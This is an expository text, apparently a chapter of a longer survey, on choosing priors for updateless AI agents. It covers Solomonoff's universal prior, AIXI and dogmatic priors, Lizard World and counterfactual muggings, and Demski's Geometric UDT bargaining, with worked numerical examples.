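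## Covering every computable world with a simplicity prior

One way to avoid leaving out a branch is to include every world that a computer program could describe. The statisticians' rules can't supply a prior over all these worlds, because each rule starts from a model that someone has written down, such as a coin with an unknown chance of heads. A general-purpose agent also needs probabilities for the models themselves. The usual proposal is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, published in 1964. It covers all computable hypotheses and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

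### Weighting hypotheses by program length

Suppose an agent receives its observations as a string of bits. To define the universal prior, the designer picks a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. This amounts to picking a programming language. The weight of a string x is

M(x) = Σ_p 2^(−ℓ(p))

where p ranges over the programs whose output starts with x, and ℓ(p) is a program's length in bits. The sum leaves out programs that only add unnecessary bits to the end of a shorter one. M(x) is then the chance that the machine prints x if someone feeds it coin flips as its program.

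*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives the example of a string that starts with ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever takes two lines, while one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones takes six. If the programs were 20 and 35 bits long, the first would have about 33,000 times the weight of the second, so the agent would expect another zero.

A second definition, which agrees with the first up to a constant factor, starts from the hypotheses:

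ξ(x) = Σ_ν w_ν ν(x)

Here ν(x) is the probability that hypothesis ν gives to x. The weight w_ν is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. Hypotheses can involve chance, such as a biased coin.

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one term, and ξ(x) ≥ w_ν ν(x) for every hypothesis ν. This property, called dominance, limits how badly the agent can predict. Suppose the true world is deterministic and has a 100-bit program. Its weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and it gives the actual observations a probability of 1, so ξ never falls below 2⁻¹⁰⁰ on them. An agent that always guesses the next bit that is more likely under ξ can make at most 100 mistakes, because each mistake at least halves ξ.

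In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) shows that a similar limit holds even if none of the hypotheses is true. To encode any string, the mixture needs at most log₂(1/w) more bits than a hypothesis with weight w. The limit applies to the total over all time, so it can't be used to predict when the mistakes will happen.

### Hutter's case for the universal prior

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, calls Solomonoff's proposal a "rigorous, essentially unique, formal, and universal solution" to the choice of hypotheses and prior. He claims it avoids several problems with the classical rules.

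The universal prior avoids the problem of zero prior probability. Under a uniform prior on the share of ravens that are black, the hypothesis that all ravens are black has probability zero, and no number of black ravens can raise it. The universal prior gives this hypothesis a positive weight because it has a short program. Suppose that weight is 2⁻¹⁰ and the rest goes to the uniform prior. The hypothesis then has a probability of about 49% after 1,000 black ravens and about 91% after 10,000.

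Hutter also claims that the universal prior doesn't depend on the choice of variable, the source of the trouble in the cube factory. A program that specifies a cube's side can specify its volume with a few extra instructions, so changing the variable adds at most those instructions and changes the weights by at most a constant factor. But a conversion that takes 10 bits can change a weight by a factor of about 1,000, and a much smaller change reversed the agent's decision in the cube example.

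*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) notes that a Bayesian should strictly choose the hypotheses before seeing the data, but scientists often think of new theories afterwards. An updateless agent has to choose its hypotheses in advance. A third advantage of a prior that contains every computable hypothesis is therefore that any computable theory proposed later already has a weight.

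*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) holds that the computable hypotheses include essentially any conceivable natural environment. Sterkenburg replies that this is still an assumption about the world and is hard to evaluate.

### The choice of programming language

Suppose a 100-bit program translates one programming language into another, and a second program of the same length translates back. The length of the shortest program for a hypothesis then differs by at most 100 bits between the languages, so the hypothesis's weight can change by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If one hypothesis gains by this factor and another loses by it, their relative weight changes by a factor of 2²⁰⁰.

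A bad language does a predictor only limited harm. In a deterministic world, 100 extra bits allow at most 100 extra mistakes, however long the agent predicts. But an updateless agent uses the weights again in every trade between branches.

Suppose two worlds, A and B, produce the same observations until a certain day, when A prints 0 and B prints 1. Omega asks for $100 after a 0, and pays $1,000 after a 1 if the agent would have paid after a 0. If the shortest program for A is 30 bits long and the shortest for B is 33, the prior odds are 8 to 1 in favour of A. Counting only these two worlds, the policy of paying has an expected value of about $22. In a language where B takes 34 bits and A still takes 30, the odds are 16 to 1 and the expected value is about −$35. If B took 133 bits, the prize would have to exceed about $10³³ for paying to be worthwhile. Earlier observations can't correct the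 odds, because both programs predict them equally well.

Neth distinguishes "natural" machines from "gruesome" ones, after a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is grue if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has yet. All the emeralds seen so far are both green and grue. In a language with a basic instruction for "grue", the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue can have a shorter program than the hypothesis that they are all green, and the agent then expects the next emerald to be blue. Neth concludes that we can't use the universal prior to explain why we should expect green unless we first justify choosing a natural machine.

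Markus Müller tried to find such a justification by letting machines simulate one another, with higher probability for simulations that need shorter translators. A stable distribution of this process could have served as a neutral weighting of machines, but Müller found that none exists.

### The dogmatic prior

The standard example of an agent with a universal prior is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It chooses its actions to maximise expected discounted future reward. AIXI updates its prior on what it observes, but the worlds it considers respond only to its actions, not to its plans, so using the prior to choose a whole policy in advance would lead to the same behaviour.

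Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a bad universal prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy. They start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and a computable policy, such as doing nothing. They then define a "hell" world that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. The new prior gives hell a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, for a small ε. Every computable world still has a positive weight, so the new prior is also universal.

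Let ε be 0.01. After rescaling, hell has a probability of about 0.99 and ξ about 0.0099. While the agent follows the policy, the two make the same predictions, so its observations don't change these probabilities. On a scale where 1 means the highest reward at every step, deviating has an expected value of at most 0.0099. If the agent expects the policy to earn 0.05, it follows the policy, even if another one would actually earn 1. It deviates only when the policy's expected reward falls to about 0.01 or less.

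The agent never explores because it could only disprove the threat by deviating, and under its prior, deviating isn't worth the risk. It learns to predict the results of its own policy correctly, but not the results of other policies, so its observations don't reveal the mistake.

Leike and Hutter describe several consequences. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and its prior favours a policy that gets every third bit right. The agent earns an average of 1/3 per bit, less than it would by guessing at random. An agent choosing between slot machines can get stuck on any machine with a positive expected payout. An agent that cares only about its next reward avoids this problem in the prediction task, because later punishment can't deter it.

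*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result to collections of worlds that don't contain the mixture ξ. For every world in the collection, the prior gives much more weight to a copy that punishes deviations.

Requiring a short translator to an ordinary machine doesn't exclude dogmatic priors. When ε is 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to run programs for the ordinary one. The reverse translator needs little more than descriptions of the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, so it can also be short if the policy is simple. Leike and Hutter add that someone would still have to choose the ordinary machine.

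If an updating agent is forced to deviate and then receives an ordinary reward, it can rule out hell and start to explore. An updateless agent can also adopt a different policy for that case, but it still gives hell its original weight in later trades between branches.

### Claims that AIXI is optimal

AIXI's supporters had called it optimal in several senses, and Leike and Hutter's results weaken the main claims. One is that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal when the worlds include all the computable ones. If a rival acts differently from a given policy at some point, there is a computable world that rewards the given policy's action forever and gives the rival nothing.

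Another claim uses a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. A policy's score is its average expected reward across all computable worlds, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the highest score if the measure uses the same machine as the agent. With a different machine, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and a policy of doing nothing can score close to the maximum.

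For an agent with a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter's result is even stronger. Some universal prior can be found for any policy that makes each action the policy takes the only optimal one, as long as the agent follows the policy. Under another universal prior, all policies are equally good, because its machine combines each of the agent's actions with a random bit, so the agent has no control over what happens. Telling a designer to use a universal prior therefore doesn't determine what the agent will do.

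*From AGI to ASI* (2026) states the remaining claim, that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under AIXI's own prior. An updateless agent applies this standard to its policy, but the standard gives no reason to choose one universal prior over another.

### Adding exploration

Adding an exploration rule can help an agent overcome a bad prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss Tor Lattimore's BayesExp method. In any computable world, the average gap between a BayesExp agent's expected reward and the best it could expect from its current position shrinks to zero, whichever universal machine the designer chose to define the prior.

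An agent could meet this standard by walking into a trap where every policy earns almost nothing, because the standard only compares policies from the agent's current position. BayesExp also has to take actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) takes the opposite approach. Its agent receives rewards near the top of the range its prior allows, so it comes to expect high rewards and avoids unfamiliar situations where they might be low. It hands control to a mentor at random times and whenever it loses confidence that high rewards will continue. The agent therefore depends on the mentor to discover better policies.

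Neither approach solves the problem for an updateless agent. If the exploration rule overrides the policy that is best under the prior, the agent is no longer updateless in the original sense. Exploration also gives the agent information about the branch it is in, but doesn't correct the weights of the other branches.

### Priors that expect the past not to repeat

Laplace's rule of succession, which follows from a uniform prior, gives an event a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) after it has happened s times in n trials. An anti-inductive prior counts the failures instead, so the probability is (n − s + 1)/(n + 2). After nine sunrises in nine days, Laplace's rule gives the next one a probability of 10/11, and the anti-inductive prior gives it 1/11.

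Expecting a change is sometimes sensible. In Dai's urn, for example, each red ball drawn makes the next less likely to be red. An agent using the reversed rule goes wrong because it expects a change everywhere. If it applied the rule to its own record, it would also see past failures as a sign that the rule was about to succeed.

A universal prior can start out anti-inductive but can't stay that way in a world with a regular pattern. Suppose a strange programming language gives the hypothesis "the sun always rises" a weight of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and gives the reversed rule the rest. The reversed rule assigns n sunrises in a row a probability of 1/(n + 1)!, which shrinks very quickly. After 28 sunrises, an updating agent gives "the sun always rises" a probability of about 87%.

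An updateless agent can plan to make the same forecasts after 28 sunrises, but when it makes tradeoffs between branches, those that start with 28 sunrises have a combined weight of only about 10⁻³⁰.

### No best prior for every world

No prior is best in every world, because raising the weight of some worlds lowers the weight of others. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Kosoy adds an argument from the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Any sensible driver swerves to avoid a rock, but two copies of an ideal driver would reach a symmetric outcome, such as flipping a coin to decide who swerves. The rock therefore does better against the ideal driver than another ideal driver would.

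Kosoy still expects one class of equivalent priors, which differ by at most a constant factor, to be the right one. Universal priors based on different machines form such a class. This works well for prediction because a constant factor adds only a limited number of mistakes.

Relying on the class of universal priors works less well for agents that act. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior belongs to that class and differs from the ordinary universal prior by at most a constant factor. Kosoy could exclude the machine that defines the dogmatic prior as an unreasonable way to measure description length, but then the designer is relying on a judgement about which machines are reasonable, as well as on the class.

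### Computable approximations

Nobody can run an agent with an exact universal prior, because no algorithm can compute it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the underlying argument in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a string by repeatedly adding the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability, or either bit if there is a tie. This string is computable, and the predictor never does better than guessing on it. If the predictor's prior had given the string a positive probability, its forecasts would eventually have become accurate. Every computable prior therefore gives some computable string a probability of zero.

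A designer can approximate the universal prior by limiting how long each program may run. Neth argues that this undermines the usual defence of letting the designer choose any machine. Exact universal priors almost surely converge on the same predictions as data accumulate, because they agree about which events have probability zero. But two computable approximations may rule out different strings, so they may never converge. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved that if one agent's prior allows something that another's rules out, the first agent must give some probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they see the same data.

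One could reply that the agent's real prior is the exact one and the approximation is only a tool for calculating with it. Neth doubts that a physical agent could have a prior it can't compute, since such an agent can only represent and act on computable probabilities.

This seems especially relevant to an updateless agent, which must compare policies using numbers it can calculate. If its designer later allows more computing time, some programs will produce output for the first time and the weights of the branches will change, much as they do between stages of a logical inductor. If the designer fixes the time limit instead, the limit becomes part of the prior, and worlds that take too long to compute get no weight.

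Sterkenburg is sceptical that the universal prior can guide this choice. For any computable prediction method, someone could choose a machine and time limit that make the method count as an approximation of the universal prior. The universal prior's special guarantee comes from dominance, which every computable approximation lacks.

Sterkenburg also doubts that the guarantee supports a preference for simplicity. Any computable positive weights over the same hypotheses would also give dominance, even without an obvious preference for short programs. The remaining advice is to include as many hypotheses as possible, and Sterkenburg asks, "did we need all this math for that?" This advice is incomplete for an updateless agent, because the relative weights of the hypotheses affect its trades.

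### Programs that stop producing output

Some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing another. No algorithm can identify all of them in advance, so the universal prior has to include them. As a result, the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than one. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) ask how an agent should value the missing probability.

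A common interpretation of the missing probability is that the agent dies and receives no further reward. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it could instead represent total ignorance about what happens next. The agent would then consider every way of dividing the missing probability among the possible continuations, and judge each policy by the division that is worst for it. Solomonoff proposed ignoring programs that have stopped and rescaling the remaining probabilities.

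In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half of the remaining probability goes missing each time the agent takes it. The first reward counts for half its value, the second for a quarter, and so on. Wyeth and Hutter calculate the values in the first row of the table, and the other rows show the values for the same world under the other interpretations.

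| Interpretation of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 0.67 |
| Ignorance, judged by the worst continuation | 1 | 1.33 |
| Rescaling, as if the world always continued | 1 | 2 |

The best policy takes action 1 under the first interpretation and action 2 under the others. The lowest possible reward here is 1, so even the worst continuation is better than death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the first two interpretations give the same values if rewards are never negative and can be zero.

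Wyeth and Hutter also replace AIXI's rewards with a utility function over whole histories, which is closer to what an updateless agent uses. They require this function to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the distant future can make only a small difference. Otherwise there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. It should press the button eventually, but waiting one more step is always better.

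Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to death, and they acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. When an updating agent receives a new observation, it learns that its world has not stopped yet, so it can ignore the branches that stopped earlier. An updateless agent still counts those branches, so its designer has to decide in advance what value to assign them.

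## Testing whether imagined worlds dictate the policy

A prior that covers every computable world includes some whose inhabitants care what the agent would do elsewhere. One is Lizard World, from Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. Its lizards admire agents that update and reward anyone whose policy is to act on Earth as an updating agent would. An updating agent refuses counterfactual muggings, so the lizards reward policies that refuse them on Earth.

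Suppose the prior gives Lizard World a weight of one in a million and Earth nearly all the rest. On Earth, Omega offers the mugging with the $1,000 prize, so the policy of paying is worth $450. Refusing is worth a millionth of the lizards' reward, so the agent refuses if that reward is above about $450 million. In Demski's version, Lizard World has a weight of one half, so any reward above $450 is enough to make the agent refuse.

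Learning that it is on Earth doesn't change the agent's decision, because its policy was already about what to do on Earth. The lizards' offer is itself a counterfactual mugging. An agent that updated on everything would ignore it, so Demski has the lizards make an exception for their offer.

As Demski points out, the claim that an updateless agent pays Omega therefore assumes that the decision doesn't affect outcomes in any other world its prior includes. That is unlikely if the prior is broad.

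### Heaven, hell and lizards

Wei Dai objected that ordinary Bayesian agents have the same problem. An agent might start out believing in a god who never intervenes on Earth but rewards people after death for not eating apples, and so avoid apples all its life. Demski agreed that any broad prior contains such heaven-and-hell hypotheses, but thought lizards were a worse problem because evidence can't weaken their influence.

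Suppose a lifetime of apples is worth $450 to an agent, and the agent assigns a prior probability of one in a million to a god who pays $1 billion to those who avoid apples. The expected reward for avoiding them is $1,000, so the agent avoids them. If it then finds evidence that is ten times as likely without the god as with it, the expected reward falls to about $100, and an updating agent starts eating apples. An updateless agent can also adopt a policy of eating apples after seeing that evidence, because this god looks only at what the agent does in the god's own world.

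Suppose lizards offer $1 billion for refusing muggings on Earth, again with a weight of one in a million. If the agent finds evidence that is ten times as likely on Earth as in Lizard World, refusing is still worth $1,000 under the prior and paying is still worth at most $450, because the lizards' reward depends on what the agent would do on Earth after finding that evidence. The hell behind a dogmatic prior resembles the god more than the lizards, because it punishes the agent in its own world and a forced deviation can disprove it.

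Builders can also correct an updating agent with feedback about how good its options are. Demski notes that such feedback would not reduce the prior weight of Lizard World, so it wouldn't help here either.

### A mugging repeated for ever

The weekly mugging on a single coin flip requires a similar sacrifice, though it involves no lizards. In Demski's full version, Omega plans to keep returning for ever. To keep the totals finite, suppose each week's money counts for 0.1% less than the previous week's, so that a dollar a week for ever is worth $1,000 today. Always paying then costs $100,000 in one branch and brings in $10 million in the other. Under an even prior, this policy is worth $4.95 million, and stopping after any number of weeks is worth less. The agent therefore keeps paying, even though it has known the result of the coin flip since the first visit.

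Demski expected readers to feel foolish about still paying in the hundredth week, and more so if Omega used a digit of pi instead of a coin. Dai thought paying every time was fine. Another reader saw little difference between this and a single mugging with a recurring payment, which seems right, since the branches and totals are the same. A third would pay for the coin but not for the digit, because a world with a different digit would conflict with everything else we know. Demski later said the example mostly persuades people who already share the intuition, and that Lizard World makes the point better.

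### Trying to keep such worlds out of the prior

Dai asked why a reasonable prior wouldn't solve the problem by giving such worlds a low probability. That works only if the probability is low enough relative to the reward. For a reward of $1 trillion, the prior would have to give Lizard World a probability below about one in two billion.

A simplicity prior doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the shortest program for Lizard World is 40 bits longer than the one for Earth. Lizard World then has about one trillionth of Earth's weight, and the reward has to exceed about $500 trillion. But describing a larger reward takes very few extra bits, since a number with a hundred zeros is easy to specify. Demski adds that the program doesn't need to single out Earth, because the lizards could judge how an agent behaves in every other world.

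If utility has an upper limit, judging many worlds might leave a smaller reward for refusing in each one. Suppose the lizards split the reward equally among a thousand worlds, while the agent gives nearly all its weight to Earth. Refusing on Earth then earns only a thousandth of the total, so if the lizards' world has a weight of one in a million, the total has to exceed $450 billion. Demski answers that the lizards might reward only agents that refuse in every world. The whole reward would then depend on refusing on Earth, and the threshold would return to about $450 million.

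A limit on utility also helps more directly. If no outcome can be worth more than $10 million to the agent, a Lizard World with a weight of one in a million contributes at most $10. But the agent would also be indifferent to any value on Earth beyond $10 million. If the designer raises the limit to $100 trillion so that the agent cares about whole economies, a weight of about five in a trillion is enough for the Lizard World to determine the policy.

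Another reader suggested that opposite worlds might cancel out, since for every world that rewards refusal, there may be one that punishes it. Demski conceded that the essay had overstated the danger, but doubted that everything cancels. With rewards and punishments of $1 trillion and weights of about one in a million, the two weights would have to agree to within about 0.05% for the worlds to cancel, but under a universal prior, a single extra bit in one world's program halves its weight.

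Limited computing power might also reduce the lizards' influence. An agent that can examine only a few worlds closely should choose likely ones, and lizards with similar limits would have little reason to examine Earth. Demski suspected that a limited agent might avoid the worst cases automatically, because it can believe in only finitely many links between branches at once. However, that limit doesn't determine which links the agent considers. Lizard World takes one sentence to describe, and anyone who mentions it to the agent could cause the agent to consider it.

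A designer could test for unwanted influence by removing an unlikely world from the prior and working out the best policy again. If the instructions for Earth change, they depended on that world. But the same test would flag the tails branch in Omega's ordinary mugging, where the designer may want the agent to pay. The two cases have the same structure, so the test can show that a world influences the policy but not whether it should.

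The imaginary critic in Demski's essay argues that this is not a problem, because an updateless agent departs from what is best on Earth only when it has a good reason, and learning would make it ignore that reason. Demski replies that "prior reason" is not the same as "good reason". The agent is justified in giving up what is best on Earth only if the prior behind that choice is trustworthy.

### Two conditions for learning

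*Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a forum entry Demski last edited in May 2026, says that updateless decision theory works well on well-defined problems with a high prior probability but "in some senses, does not learn". The 2024 essay proposes two conditions that would make an agent learn. Let P₀ be the starting prior, and Pₙ that prior updated on the agent's first n observations.

Demski's Learning-UDT condition requires that, for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility under Pₙ. This includes P₀, so an agent that meets the condition is still updateless in the long run. But the decisions that are best under P₀ must eventually also be best under P₁, P₂ and all the later distributions.

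Suppose Omega flips a new coin every week and the agent sees each result before deciding. An agent that always pays meets the condition. Under Pₙ, the coins after week n are still unknown, so paying is best in every later week. Now suppose Omega flips one coin in the first week and uses that result every week. If the coin lands heads, paying every week is best under P₀, but refusing every week is best under P₁. No policy can do both, so an agent with an even prior can't meet the condition in this game.

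The other condition, Eventual Learning, requires the agent to use a more informed prior as time passes. At time t, the agent follows the policy that is best under the distribution P with index f(t), where f grows without limit. This resembles using an early stage of a logical inductor, but it applies to observations as well as calculations.

Suppose f(t) is the square root of t, rounded down, and the agent sees Omega's coin land heads at step 10. If Omega asks for $100 at every step from then on, the agent pays 90 times. At step 100 it switches to a prior that includes the coin and stops paying. By then it has lost $9,000, but if the coin had landed tails, it would have collected $900,000. If Omega flips a new coin at each step, the same agent pays every time from step 2 onwards, because the prior it uses never includes the latest coin. It also stops obeying the lizards once its prior includes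 enough evidence that it is on Earth.

Eventual Learning doesn't specify how slowly f should grow. If f(t) equals t, the agent is an ordinary updating agent and refuses every mugging. Demski wants the agent to learn slowly enough to pay when each coin is new. He doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning.

The imaginary critic objects to both approaches. An agent that gradually updates will contradict its earlier plans. At step 9 of the example with a single coin, it would want to commit to keep paying after step 100, which gives it a reason to rewrite itself. Demski replies that nobody has proved that a fully updateless agent would leave itself unchanged either, and that one with a broad prior would probably modify itself out of ignorance.

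The alternative is to keep the agent updateless and choose a prior that limits how much branches can affect one another. The critic says the designer must then explain why reality has the same limit, or admit to giving the agent a delusion. Demski concedes that reality doesn't rule out Lizard World, but compares the limit to assuming that the world contains no traps, as researchers do when they study learning.

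A trap is an action that the agent can never undo. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example with two possible environments. In one, a certain first move leads to heaven forever and any other leads to hell, and in the other the results are reversed. No agent can do well in both, because it must choose before learning anything, so a theory that guarantees successful learning has to exclude such cases. A mugging that lasts forever resembles a trap because no amount of later evidence releases an updateless agent from it.

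Demski leaves open which rich priors meet the Learning-UDT condition. Such a prior would have to be broad enough for the agent to learn about many kinds of decision problem, including muggings, but give worlds like Lizard World too little weight to interfere. Demski credits another researcher with some progress but gives no example of such a prior.

### Hypotheses that care about other branches

Values in one branch can also depend on what happens in another, as the lizards' rewards do. In the earlier example, the "nosy neighbors" care about both the universe where humans value puppies and the one where humans value rainbows. As a result, an AI with a 50/50 prior makes only rainbows, even after it learns that humans value puppies.

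Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) explains how the value of one universe could depend on what happens in another. Someone in the puppy universe might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow universe. If a hypothesis counts simulated rainbows, the value it assigns to the puppy universe would then depend on what the AI does in the rainbow universe. Mathematics alone may create this dependence, since somewhere it contains a good description of both universes. Beliefs can have the same effect. If Omega destroys puppies in one universe because of what it predicts the AI would do in the other, then what the AI would do there matters even to someone who cares only about the first.

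The designer could give such hypotheses a probability of zero, but Demski thinks human values may be like this. A reader of the post made a similar point by objecting to the name "nice neighbors" for hypotheses without such concerns, since these neighbors wouldn't mind if everyone around them were being tortured.

### Bargaining from the updating agent's policy

Geometric UDT treats the hypotheses as parties to a bargain. The starting point is the policy b that an updating agent would follow. Let Vᵢ(d) be the expected utility of policy d if hypothesis i is true. The agent chooses the policy that maximises the product of the gains:

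Π_i [Vᵢ(d) − Vᵢ(b)]

This is Nash's bargaining rule, with the updating agent's policy as the outcome if the parties fail to agree. Demski intends it to model some ideas from *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023), which lets agents revise their priors when they think of new possibilities.

The table shows each policy's value under each hypothesis when humans care about both universes under either hypothesis. The updating agent makes whatever humans value, so the gains in the last column are relative to 90 and 100.

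| Policy | If humans value puppies | If humans value rainbows | Average under even prior | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 | +90, −100 |
| Only rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 | −90, +100 |
| What humans value | 90 | 100 | 95 | 0, 0 |
| What humans don't value | 90 | 100 | 95 | 0, 0 |

Making only rainbows is best under the even prior, but it scores 90 lower than the updating policy under the puppy hypothesis, so the bargain excludes it. Mixing puppies and rainbows in other proportions doesn't help, because raising the score under one hypothesis lowers it under the other. The AI therefore keeps to the updating policy, although the rule ranks making what humans don't value just as highly, because both policies produce one universe of puppies and one of rainbows.

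The formula needs a restriction because, as a reader pointed out, two losses multiply to give a positive number. If the AI made nothing, the gains would be −90 and −100, and their product of 9,000 would exceed the product for every policy in the table. The agent must therefore consider only policies that do at least as well as the updating policy under every hypothesis.

### The honest prior and the fair prior

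Demski distinguishes the honest prior, which represents the designer's beliefs, from a fair prior, which would lead an ordinary updateless agent to the outcome of the bargain. A fair prior exists if no other policy does better than the bargained one under one hypothesis without doing worse under another, because by a general theorem, any policy that meets this condition is best under some set of weights on the hypotheses.

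In the example with puppies and rainbows, let w be the prior's weight on puppies. Making only puppies is worth 180w, making only rainbows is worth 200(1 − w), and the updating policy is worth 90w + 100(1 − w). The updating policy is at least as good as making only puppies if w is at most 10/19, and at least as good as making only rainbows if w is at least 10/19. The fair prior therefore gives puppies a weight of 10/19, or about 0.526.

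At that weight, all four policies are worth about 94.7. The updating policy is therefore no better than the others under the fair prior, and an agent given only this prior could still make nothing but rainbows. If the weight rises to 0.53, making only puppies becomes the best policy. The designer would have to specify the policy as well as the prior.

The tie arises because a second universe full of puppies is worth as much as the first, and half a universe is worth half as much. Suppose instead that a share s of a universe is worth 90√s if it contains puppies and 100√s if it contains rainbows. The updating policy is still worth 90 under one hypothesis and 100 under the other. If the AI divides each universe equally between puppies and rainbows, the values rise to 127 and 141, and no other division gives a larger product of gains. The fair prior is again 10/19 on puppies, but equal division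 is now the only best policy under it.

Honest and fair priors can differ much more than this. Suppose the designer gives the puppy hypothesis a probability of only 1%, and the other numbers stay the same. Under the honest prior, an updateless agent gives puppies less than 0.01% of each universe, which has a value of 1.6 under the puppy hypothesis. The basic bargain does not depend on the designer's probabilities, so it still divides each universe equally.

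Demski also suggests raising each gain to the power of its hypothesis's prior probability before multiplying. This variant has the advantage that splitting one hypothesis into two identical halves doesn't change the result. In the example, it gives puppies about 26% of each universe, which is worth 91 to the puppy hypothesis. An updating agent would give that hypothesis 90, and under this variant no hypothesis, however unlikely, gets less than it would from an updating agent.

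### Whether making only rainbows is a mistake

A forum user called cousin_it, whose discussion with Demski inspired the post, thinks that making only rainbows is right if the values are as described. Both universes matter equally under each hypothesis, so there is no point in finding out which universe the AI is in, and rainbows take fewer resources to make.

Demski agreed with this if the even weights are the best description of what people want. But he argued that if the weights express uncertainty about people's true values, making only rainbows is an avoidable catastrophe whenever people actually value puppies. In reply, cousin_it asked whether this distinction still holds if people care about both universes under both hypotheses.

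Demski compared the argument to a statistician's search for an unbiased estimator. The argument assumes there are true values and looks for a guarantee that holds whatever they are, and Demski wrote that Geometric UDT is better by those values. This is correct when the alternative is an updating agent, since no hypothesis loses from the bargain, but not when the alternative is making only rainbows. If humans value rainbows in both universes, making only rainbows is worth 200 and the bargain only 100.

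The bargain therefore protects people from the worst outcome but lowers average utility by 5 units under the honest prior. If that prior and the utilities already include everything people care about, there is no reason to accept the loss. It may be worth accepting if the builders don't trust their own numbers.

Other readers questioned whether the example describes human uncertainty at all. One suggested that people want an AI to follow a good process for working out what they value, and that they don't assign even odds to two fixed answers. Another proposed the simpler fix of having the AI prefer that its actions match what it observes about humans locally, without trying to make every universe match. This would remove the conflict, but also any real concern that people have about other worlds.

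### Dividing the prior into hypotheses

The bargain requires the designer to divide the prior into hypotheses, and the division can determine which muggings the agent accepts. If the whole prior counts as one hypothesis, the product has a single factor, so the agent maximises its expected utility under the prior and pays Omega. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying loses $100 under the heads hypothesis and gains nothing there, so the bargain rules it out.

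Demski's toy bargain over five visits, in which paying twice was best, avoids this because it has a different starting point. Both branches end up with nothing if they fail to agree, so the paying branch still gains from an agreement that leaves it with $300. If the starting point were instead the updating agent's policy, both branches would begin with $500, and the agent would never pay. The bargain's fair prior is also far from even. An agent that maximises expected money would have to give the paying branch a weight of 100/101 for two payments to be as good as any other number.

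Demski doesn't apply Geometric UDT to Lizard World, but if Earth and Lizard World are separate hypotheses, the formula rules out paying Omega even if the lizards' reward is only $1, whatever weight they have. The reward no longer has to exceed $450 million. The updating agent refuses muggings on Earth, so the lizards already have what they want. Paying Omega would gain $450 for Earth but lose the lizards' reward, so the bargain excludes it.

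The bargain does protect Earth if the lizards demand something that an updating agent would never do. If they reward agents for burning their savings on Earth, complying would leave the Earth hypothesis worse off than the updating policy would, so the agent keeps its money. Imagined worlds can therefore stop the agent from improving on the updating policy, but they can't make Earth worse off than that policy would, at least on average within the Earth hypothesis.

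### Opposed hypotheses

Demski mainly worries that one pair of opposed hypotheses can prevent every gain. Suppose that under one hypothesis, humans want as many cats as possible, and under another, they want as few as possible. Any policy that raises the gain under one hypothesis lowers it under the other by the same amount, so both gains must be zero. Now suppose the AI could divide each universe between puppies and rainbows, as in the version with square roots, without changing the number of cats. The gains under the puppy and rainbow hypotheses would be 37 and 41, but the product of all four gains would be 37 × 41 × 0 × 0 = 0, the same as if the AI kept the updating policy.

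Demski agreed with a reader that ignoring the pair would then be better for some hypotheses and worse for none. This repair works only if ignoring such pairs leaves other hypotheses to consider. In the extreme case, every hypothesis about human values has an exact opposite, so any change that is better for one hypothesis is worse for another. Demski expects this to be common when designers use machine learning, which can produce a very broad range of hypotheses.

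For such cases, Demski suggests bargaining only within a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes the true human values. The agent could then ignore the hypothesis that humans want as few cats as possible, or the one about lizards. But Demski hasn't worked out how to choose the coalition, and the designer would have to decide which hypotheses to leave out before the agent starts bargaining.

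## Deciding when to commit and whether the prior may change

A designer who must choose an agent's hypotheses before it starts would like plenty of time to think about them. But other agents can make waiting a disadvantage, and an agent that commits early may later think of a possibility that its prior left out.

### Commitment races

Suppose that in the game of Chicken, each driver loses 10 units of utility in a crash, loses 1 by swerving, and loses nothing by going straight if the other driver swerves. If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other has to choose between losing 1 and losing 10, and so swerves. The first driver gains by giving up an option, as long as the other finds out in time to swerve.

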